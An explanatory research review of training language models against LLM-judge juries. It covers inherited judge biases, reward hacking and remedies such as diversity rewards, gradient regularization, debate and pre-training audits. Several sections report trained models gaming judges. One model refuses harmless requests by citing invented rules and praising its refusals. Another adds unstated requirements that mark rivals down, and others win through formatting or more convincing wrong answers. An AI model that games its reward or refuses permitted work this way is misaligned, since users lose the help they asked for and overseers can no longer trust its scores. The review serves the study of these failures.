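The paper attributes the weak MT-Bench result to a decline in Qwen3-8B, which had become the main opponent. But Qwen3-8B cannot have declined, because its answers were stored before training and never changed. The falling scores cited in the paper belong to a separate model trained against Qwen3-8B.

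Strict matching was also risky. With a T of 20, the program switched abruptly from one opponent to the next, and the trained model's win rate on an older version of AlpacaEval fell from 50.8 to 43.6 percent between steps 700 and 900. The win rate reached 51.3 percent with a T of 200 and 49.7 percent with a T of 2,000, which makes the draw almost random.

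## Which of the jury's errors the trained model inherits

The trained model inherits the jury's errors about whole kinds of story, such as ranking comedies below equally good tragedies. The jury is not used after training, so its errors affect later texts only through the changes they made to the model's weights. An error about comedies recurs in many groups, and each time the update makes comedy less probable. If the jury misjudges a single story, perhaps because most jurors misread its last line, the model learns nothing from the error that applies to other prompts.

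In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), Yue and Vance tested this distinction in 814 training runs. They used factual questions instead of stories so they could check the judges' verdicts against known answers.

### Questions with the option to abstain

Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, either answered a short question or replied "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO with groups of eight and 750 training questions, and ended with a test on about 750 new questions.

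Five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters received only the question and the answer, and output a probability that the answer was right. In other runs, the reward came from the answer key, from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or from a judge that received the reference answer.

When the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted every answer it rated above 0.5, it let many wrong answers through, and the trained models learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the judges' thresholds. In a moderate setting, a judge accepted as many of the untrained model's answers as were right according to the answer key. In the strict setting, it accepted only 35 percent, so it had to reject many right answers. On one of the three question sets, 83 percent of Llama's answers were right, and a strict judge rejected more than half of those.

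### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model usually learned that answer for that question only. On training questions, judges were 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to reward wrong answers from the models they had trained. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The result was even clearer for an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of all wrong answers, with no pattern a model could learn. Once trained, the model got 83 to 85 percent of its wrong answers to training questions accepted, but only 35 to 36 percent of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

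The model needed repetition to memorize these answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge rewarded rose by 12 points when each question appeared a second time, but extra training steps without further repeats added little. A developer who uses each story prompt only once should therefore see few memorized mistakes.

Correct verdicts on single answers did not carry over much to the trained models either. Yue and Vance compared these models with the untrained model under a simple rule, by which it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet 0.3 points above it. The better graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

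Errors about single texts can still slow learning, though results on reasoning tasks differ on how much. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models did nearly as well with up to 30 percent wrong labels as with correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20 to 30 percent of labels were wrong, and found no error rate that was harmless.

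### Capitals of former states

In one set of 750 training questions, seventeen asked for the capital of a former state. Before training, Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, below its threshold of 0.98.

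Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states. Before training, the Llama model answered 187 of these questions correctly. After training, it replied "I don't know" to 98 percent of those 187, including the ones about Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, but to only 1 percent of the questions about present-day countries that it had previously answered correctly. The Qwen model refused to answer 82 percent of the former-state questions it had answered correctly before training.

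Part of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the researchers used the answer key but randomly rejected some right answers, models that abstained about equally often lost 50 percent of these capitals with Llama and 19 percent with Qwen.

To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, they copied the Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed list and removed the judge from training. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers:

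| Rejected answers out of twelve | Former-state capitals refused, Llama | Former-state capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, and some are uncertain. With no rejections, one Llama run refused 9 percent of the capitals and the other 54 percent. Rejecting all twelve answers still had a large effect in both models. The effect was even larger in the moderate setting, where Llama refused 5 percent of the capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90 percent when it rejected them.

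The trained models also exaggerated the judges' preferences. The strict OLMo-2 judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day countries. The model trained with this judge refused to answer 89 percent of the questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day countries.

The reward may explain this. A correct answer about a former state earns 0.16 on average, one about a present-day country earns 0.54, and abstaining earns 0.5. If the model can recognize the kind of question but cannot predict the verdict on each answer, it gets the highest reward by refusing every question about former states and answering every question about present-day countries.

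Unlike the memorized answers, this loss did not depend on repeated questions. In a test on another set of questions, the model picked up a judge's rejections about as strongly when it saw 3,840 questions once as when it saw 750 questions about five times. Using fresh prompts therefore protects against memorized mistakes, but the model can still inherit a judge's mistakes about a whole category.

A better judge did help. With Sonnet as the judge, at its ordinary threshold, the trained models never refused to name a capital they had known.

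### How the loss stayed hidden

Training changed when the models answered but left most of their knowledge of the capitals intact. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 95 percent of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen correctly named 90 percent.

Accuracy and abstention rates did not show the loss because the judges mainly changed which questions the models refused, not how many. Models trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate.

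In the moderate setting, the Llama models that refused 90 percent of former-state capitals abstained on 6 percent of the ordinary test questions, while those that refused 5 percent of the capitals abstained on 8 percent of the test questions. The ordinary test contained 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, too few to affect the overall figures much.

Counting the judges' rejections by question type pointed to a second loss, on questions that ask which country a place is in. Models trained by strict judges refused 83 percent of new questions of this type that Llama had reliably answered before. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42 percent, and those trained with the answer key refused 3 percent.

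### A majority vote of five judges

The jury in this study accepted an answer if at least three of its five members did. In the strict setting, the trained models refused to name 85 percent of the former-state capitals that Qwen could name before training and 95 percent of those that Llama could.

Voting failed because the judges rejected the same right answers. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. The jury therefore rejected ten or eleven of the twelve crucial training answers, about as many as a single strict judge.

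A jury might still help by making such strictness unnecessary. The five judges together could let through as few wrong answers as a single judge while rejecting only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, compared with four to eight for single judges. Yue and Vance did not train a model with this more lenient jury, but in the fixed-list experiment, four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category.

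### Length and other features of form

The form of an answer also carried over to new questions, because a model can write a long answer to any question. In eight runs, the grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, and all eight models gave longer answers to new questions.

The table compares several kinds of error by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions. A value of 0 means that nothing carried over, and 1 means that everything did:

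| Error in the reward | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all judges accept | 0.26 |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

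Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one judge makes, but those mistakes barely spread to new questions. It leaves in place the mistakes that all judges share, which spread more.

A preference for a certain form can also be useful. With the OLMo-2 judge, Llama began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct.

### From short answers to stories

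The rewards in these experiments were pointwise, and the answers were a few words long and either right or wrong. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in 1,200 harmless open-ended requests from ten categories. The judges' mistaken rejections did not concentrate in any category, so the researchers did not train a model. Any conclusion about tournaments among stories is therefore mostly inference.

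A tournament helps keep the model from inheriting some of the jury's biases. If the prompt is for a comedy and all eight candidates are comedies, a jury's dislike of comedy cannot affect which one wins.

The protection disappears when the prompt leaves the genre open. Suppose that comedies win 45 percent of their pairings with equally good serious stories, and that a share q of the model's stories are comedies. The expected win rates are

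$$W_{\text{comedy}} = 0.5\,q + 0.45\,(1-q), \qquad W_{\text{serious}} = 0.55\,q + 0.5\,(1-q)$$

The difference is always 0.05, so comedies remain at a disadvantage however rare they become. The decline slows only because fewer groups contain a comedy. A mild bias against comedies could therefore remove most of them in a long training run, unless a KL penalty or another reward counteracts it.

Dialect is harder to protect, even when the prompt asks for it, because candidates can use more or less of it. If a jury slightly prefers standard English, then in every group of candidates, the one that uses the least dialect has an advantage.

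Some automated judges favor one variety of English over another. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed less with people about texts in African American Language than about texts in mainstream English. The models also favored replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), eight reward models scored the two varieties differently and two showed no clear difference, but the preferred variety changed with the task. An average over all tasks could therefore hide the bias.

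Judges also make more errors in some genres of writing than in others. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that general-purpose language models matched human preferences between pieces of writing only 53.9 percent of the time, with very large differences between genres. Those models are now old, and low accuracy in a genre does not prove that a judge is biased against it.

Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by category before training. For stories, a developer could have the jury compare versions of the same story in two dialects, or stories from different genres that readers rate equally. If one dialect or genre consistently lost, that would be a warning, though the experiments with capitals suggest that the trained model's preference may be much stronger than the jury's.

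### Preferences hidden in meaningless text

A judge's preference can also pass to the trained model through patterns that no human reader would notice. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences. A second copy, which was told in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, chose between the sequences. Training the first copy on those choices made it more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

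*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the effect under GRPO with groups of eight. The models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and another copy of the same model, one that favored a particular animal, scored them. In 17 of 46 valid setups, the trained model showed a statistically significant shift in preference toward that animal. The effect remained in two setups where Kim and Choi replaced the judge's scores with ranks, so a tournament's rankings could in principle transmit it too.

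The effects were small, and only two setups changed which animals the trained models actually named. The reward was also the probability the judge assigned to the text rather than a verdict on its quality. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to be careful with juries made up of copies of the trained model.

### Stories that become more alike

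The most direct evidence about fiction comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write stories that a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, preferred to human stories written for the same prompts. GPT-5.5 then labeled 200 of the resulting stories by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing.

More than half of the trained model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones. About 30 percent were overwritten, compared with almost none from models trained by other methods. The model's stories were the least varied of any model's in the comparison and the furthest from the human stories.

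A stronger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human writing but limited the gain in win rate. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty works on individual tokens, whereas an ominous tone is a property of the whole story. A story can be ominous throughout and still contain few improbable words.

This experiment used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and compared the model's stories with human ones, so it did not test a jury or a round-robin. It also did not measure whether the judge prefers ominous stories when quality is equal. If it does and the preference is specific to that judge, a mixed jury might dilute it. But the trained model also had a higher win rate against human stories than the untrained model when GPT-5.5 judged, so the two judges may share some of that preference.

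*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* reports a similar loss of variety when candidates compete with each other. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model for role-play and sorted its answers into clusters by meaning. The untrained model's answers formed 3.28 clusters on average, and training on pairwise verdicts reduced this to 1.84. Ordinary GRPO with pointwise scores reduced it to 1.98, so pairwise comparison did not clearly hurt variety more than scoring did.

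Uniform fiction has causes other than judges' rewards. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models from different developers reused the same plot moves and favored tidy, single-track plots.

The model can lose variety even if the jury judges every pair correctly. If ominous stories are slightly better on average, correct verdicts will lead the model to write mostly ominous stories. Jurors compare two texts at a time, and none of them assesses whether the eight candidates are too similar. A reader who asks for several ideas may prefer a varied set, even if some of its stories are a little weaker.

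### Rewarding variety directly

One remedy is to give candidates extra reward for differing from the rest of their group. In the role-play experiment, this raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27, still below the untrained model's 3.28. It also lowered the score for general answer quality from 2.81 to 2.60.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards variety in genre, style, tone and names. A language model sorts the stories for each prompt into categories, and a story gets a higher reward if its categories are not overrepresented. With eight stories and three styles, the ideal split is three, three and two. Stories below a minimum quality get no reward for variety, so a model cannot raise its reward just by writing something strange. Combined with extra training on fiction, the method raised measures of diversity by more than 9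 percent on average over alternative methods. It assessed quality with basic checks, such as whether the story was complete and followed the prompt, rather than with a tournament.

A reward for variety can also go wrong when a language model measures the variety. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems in ways that a Qwen judge considered different. According to a GPT judge that was not used in training, the model's solutions were less varied than those of a model trained for quality alone.

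Damani and colleagues instead trained a second model to distinguish human stories from the generator's, using short descriptions of plot, style and tone. A story earned a reward only if it beat the human story, and the reward was larger if the second model classified it as human-written. Once ominous stories became unusually common, they were easier to identify as machine-written and earned less. This kept the stories varied and much closer to human ones, while the win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, slightly less than when training on the judge's verdicts alone. The method needs a large collection of human stories, here 25,000, and favors whatever mix of styles that collection contains.

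## What happens when a model is trained hard against its jury

The models in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* inherited their judges' blind spots. A model can also exploit such blind spots to write texts that win without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Why agreement on ordinary texts is not enough

Developers usually test a jury on texts that weren't optimized to win its votes. Suppose that one story in 10,000 has a feature that makes every juror vote for that story. On an ordinary test, this flaw lowers the jury's accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. In training, GRPO reinforces the feature each time it appears, and a feature that wins every pairing can spread to nearly every story. The jury's accuracy on the test is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the stories the model writes.

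Even without odd features, picking the story with the highest score partly selects for error. A jury's score is the story's quality plus an error. The errors may average zero over all stories, but the highest-scoring story usually has both high quality and a positive error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of that story's score lead over a typical story is error.

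### How far a jury can overrate its favorite

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive an upper limit on this effect. In their setting, J jurors score K texts for the same prompt, and a program averages the scores and keeps the text with the highest average. If each juror's error has variance σ², the variance v of the jury's average error is σ² divided by the number of effective votes. The average amount by which the jury overrates the text it picks is then at most

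$$\sqrt{2\,v\,\ln K}$$

The formula leaves out any error that is the same for all K texts, because it cannot change which text wins. It also assumes that very large errors are at least about as rare as under a bell curve. On average, the quality lost by not picking the best text is at most twice this limit.

The table applies the formula to several juries, using the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured:

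| Jury | Texts to choose from | Limit, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 8 | 2.04 |
| One judge | 64 | 2.88 |
| Five jurors, correlation 0.391 | 64 | 2.07 |
| Unlimited jurors, correlation 0.391 | 64 | 1.80 |
| Five independent jurors | 64 | 1.29 |

Five correlated jurors choosing among 64 texts have about the same limit as one judge choosing among 8. The five jurors amount to about two effective votes, which halves the logarithm of 64 and is equivalent to replacing 64 with its square root, 8. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from Kohli's judges, who were classifying pairs of sentences, not rating stories.

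The limit grows by only 41 percent as the number of texts rises from 8 to 64. But it applies to selection from a fixed generator. Training changes the generator, so later texts may contain larger errors than any in the original batch. Afrin and Shihab extend the limit to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the jurors' errors stay equally well-behaved at every step. They say this condition can fail when a model trains on the scores. Their analysis also concerns numerical scores, not pairwise votes.

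One experiment tested selection with a very small model that wrote 32 answers to each mathematics question. On 120 test questions, choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single judge. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 percent of the questions, so both methods usually missed a correct answer when there was one. Four other, more elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average, within the precision of the test.

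### Why disagreement does not reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to spot doubtful rewards by watching for disagreement among the jurors. Afrin and Shihab show why this misses the most dangerous errors. Suppose that each juror's error is the sum of a part that all jurors share and an independent part u of its own. Averaging the scores divides the variance of the independent part by J but leaves the shared part at full size. The disagreement among the jurors, however, depends only on the independent part:

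$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

A jury whose members agree more can be less reliable, because they may share the same errors. For example, if five jurors' errors each have a variance of 1 and 90 percent of that variance is shared, their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of their average error is 0.92. If none of the variance is shared, their disagreement rises to 0.80 and the variance of their average error falls to 0.20.

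The scores alone cannot show whether a story deserves them. If all five jurors give a story 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and have a feature that adds three points with every juror. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure from outside the jury, such as a fact check or a human rating.

Errors in the outside measure look exactly like an error that the jurors share, so erratic ratings from a human reader make the jury's shared error appear larger than it is. Using two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, but good ones are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

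### The Meta and Yale experiment

The pairwise experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale extended a larger one with pointwise scores, which also compared reasoning judges with judges that answer immediately. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and treated its preferences as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores on about 164,000 examples. Most of the reasoning judges also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three text generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores.

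When the training judges answered immediately, most of the generators eventually earned the top score of 9 from them. The reference judge's ratings rose at first and then fell. A larger training judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

When the training judges reasoned, the reference judge's ratings kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The table compares five training judges. It shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

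| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, answers at once | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasons, but did not learn from the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, reasons | 89.3 | Rose |

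Agreement on ordinary texts did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement led to high ratings from the reference judge. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than those that used about 200, and neither group did as well as the judges that used nearly 1,000.

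The high ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In every one, the model refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule against it, and added text praising the refusal. One of the refused requests was for a short essay about habits that lead to success.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The table includes a second Llama model, which trained on win rates from a pairwise reasoning judge:

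| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on pairwise win rates | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on pointwise scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The small model trained on win rates had learned a trick for winning comparisons. It added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the other answer down for not meeting them. As a result, these scores made the model look almost as good at writing as o3, one of the strongest models of 2025.

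GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, so the trick was not specific to the training judge. A jury of the small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have voted for these texts too, although Liu and colleagues did not test one. OpenAI made two of those three models, so the result is weaker evidence about a jury of unrelated models. Generators based on Qwen models did not reach similar scores on the benchmark, so the trick was not inevitable.

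### Wrong answers that convince three judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a jury drawn from three model families, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it with direct preference optimization to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch.

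Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted in one training run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
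| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Jury of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training, the jury's rate averaged 65 percent over three runs. The jury accepted an answer only if the verdict was unanimous, so a majority vote on the same answers would have accepted at least as many wrong ones.

Using the jury as the reward did not solve the problem. The share of wrong answers that all three jurors accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, again with no change in accuracy. The jury was still harder to fool than the single judge, which accepted roughly 90 percent of wrong answers after the model was trained on its verdicts. But Qwen3-14B, which was not on the jury, also accepted more of the wrong answers after the jury training, 85 percent compared with 56 percent before.

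Zhou attributes the effect to all three jurors responding to how plausible an answer looks. As training makes wrong answers more plausible, each juror becomes more likely to accept them, and so does the jury under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favor can never hurt an answer. Wrong answers became cleaner and shorter after training, so padding cannot explain the effect.

This setting is unusually hard for a judge. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. When Zhou let the models reason first, 76 to 88 percent of their answers were correct before training, and the gap after training was at most 12.5 percentage points. The outcome also varied between runs, with reward hacking in three of the five runs that trained Gemma.

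Selection without training had a similar effect. When a small model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one its own judge rated highest, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. The true pass rate rose only from 27 percent for a random program to 29 percent for the selected one.

In mathematics, the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's. It accepted 1.2 percent of them, compared with 72 percent when it was told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer and accepted only an exact match. When this version supplied the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

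The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of these problems when it could reason. On coding problems, the smallest judge did worse with the method because its own solutions were mostly wrong. A story has no answer to write down in advance, but a juror could choose criteria before reading any candidates. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by having the reference judge write criteria from the prompt alone. The criteria raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but did not stop reward hacking, perhaps because that judge still judged without reasoning.

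### A question-answering model that learned a format

Reward hacking can also appear by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a separate set of questions, its judged accuracy jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent around step 400, but only 6.7 percent of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had started formatting its answers with headings, bullet points and bold type, which led the judge to mark them correct. The jump did not occur in three other models trained in the same project, or in the same model trained with other rewards.

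Many systems that search for documents and then write an answer have a related problem, because they use an LLM judge internally to improve their output. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that LLM judges cannot fairly evaluate a system that can learn to satisfy them. It recommends tests based on human-compiled lists of facts that a language model could not work out from the question alone. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the jump to 95 percent shows that the concern is reasonable.

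### Limits on drift and gradient regularization

A KL penalty is the traditional safeguard against drift from the starting model. Liu and colleagues added one when training with judges that gave pointwise scores and answered immediately, and reward hacking still occurred. The penalty also restricts useful changes, since it penalizes a better story as much as a trick that moves the probabilities equally far.

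Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a penalty on steepness instead of distance. They argue that two nearly identical texts should be nearly equal in quality, so a reward that differs sharply between them is probably wrong. Training should therefore avoid narrow peaks, where a small change to the model would lose much of the reward. The training goal becomes

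$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where φ stands for the model's weights, J is its average reward, the gradient ∇J measures how steeply that reward changes with the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on math problems, graded by a judge three times its size that could see the correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew suddenly as the model began to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. The penalty prevented the collapse and led to a better model. In training with reward models, the penalty also produced higher win rates than a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge.

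These results make gradient regularization more promising than a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues did not test it on tournament win rates or juries. They also say their theory does not rule out mistakes that cover a broad, flat region. A jury's preference for ominous stories could be a mistake of this kind, because small changes to an ominous story usually leave it ominous.

### Changing the prompt, the criteria or the jurors

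Liu and colleagues wrote rules against adversarial outputs into the judge's prompt before their main experiments. After the refusal trick appeared anyway, they changed the prompt's format and content and added instructions aimed at that trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

When the reward comes from a checklist, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes which items count during training by leaving some out. This limits how often any single item can influence the updates, so a model gains less from satisfying one badly worded item. The method would not correct a judge that is too generous on every item.

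A developer could vary the jurors in a similar way, for example by drawing one of three at random for each prompt. No one appears to have tested whether this reduces reward hacking. It would take fewer model calls than using all three jurors, but average vote shares over many prompts would be about the same, so errors common to all three would remain.

Another option is to give the judge arguments from an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) describes training on mathematics problems with rewards from an LLM judge. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising, but its true accuracy peaked and then fell. The problem was smaller when two models argued against each other to convince the judge. An opponent might also point out an invented fact in a research report, but it is less clear what would settle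 an argument about which of two stories is better.

### Testing judges before training

A developer can look for a judge's weaknesses in advance by showing it flawed texts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that this test is incomplete without a second one, which measures how often the starting model writes such texts. GRPO can reinforce a flaw only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. They multiply the two rates by the number of texts per training step and call the result exposure:

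$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{rate of writing the flaw} \times \text{rate at which the judge accepts it}$$

With 256 texts per step, a flaw that appears in 2 percent of texts and passes the jury 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3, meaning about three flawed texts pass per step. A flaw that passes 90 percent of the time but appears in only one text in a thousand has an exposure of about 0.2. The model is therefore more likely to exploit the first flaw.

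Lyu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges, one at a time. Each judge compared the model's answers with reference answers. The researchers had added examples of 14 crude flaws, such as empty answers or bare claims to be correct, to the model's earlier training. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

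A judge's ordinary accuracy was again a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. The more accurate of two related judges (97.9 percent against 93.3) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. Blocking a known flaw did not always stop the exploitation, because the model could switch to the flaw with the next-highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted the next flaw in three of four such runs.

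The audit can find only flaws that someone has listed and that the starting model already produces. Without the added examples, 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 flaws, and the model exploited none of them within 300 steps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge's ratings did not climb steeply until at least step 700. A developer would therefore need to repeat the audit during a long training run.

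The audit gives some support to using juries to catch crude flaws. One of the seven judges accepted each flaw on at most 0.4 percent of problems, while others accepted some flaws more than half the time. Unrelated jurors with such different weaknesses could outvote one another's mistakes. But Lyu and colleagues did not test a jury or pairwise verdicts, and persuasive errors like those in Zhou's experiment are harder to outvote.

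In these runs the model exploited flaws only on hard problems. On easy problems most honest answers also earned the full reward, so exploiting a flaw gained the model little. A round-robin tournament may also remove this protection, because a text that fools the jury into preferring it to every rival gets the highest win rate in its group, however good the honest texts are.

### Outside judges and human readers

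An outside judge rates the trained model's texts but does not supply the reward. If the training reward rises while the outside judge's ratings fall, the model is probably exploiting something specific to the training judge. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern with their reference judge when they trained with judges that answered immediately. A developer tracking the reference judge's ratings could have stopped training near their peak. Liu and colleagues' pairwise runs showed the same divergence.

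The warning fails when the outside judge shares the jury's weakness. The reference judge missed the refusal trick, GPT-4.1 rewarded it on a benchmark, and Qwen3-14B accepted most of the wrong answers that Zhou's jury had rewarded. Adding another language model to the evaluation is therefore much less useful than adding a different kind of check. For a research report, a program or a person can compare claims with the cited sources. For a story, human readers are almost the only option.

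Reading the texts exposed the trick that the automated judges missed. A person can quickly notice when a response to an essay request contains no essay. A small sample can reveal a common trick. If 5 percent of a model's stories contain the same trick, someone who reads 60 random stories has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

No published study appears to have tested whether regular human checks during training prevent reward hacking by a jury-trained model. People can also be fooled, and Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. Readers will easily notice a missing essay, but they may miss an invented statistic unless they look it up, or a repeated plot unless they read many stories by the same model.
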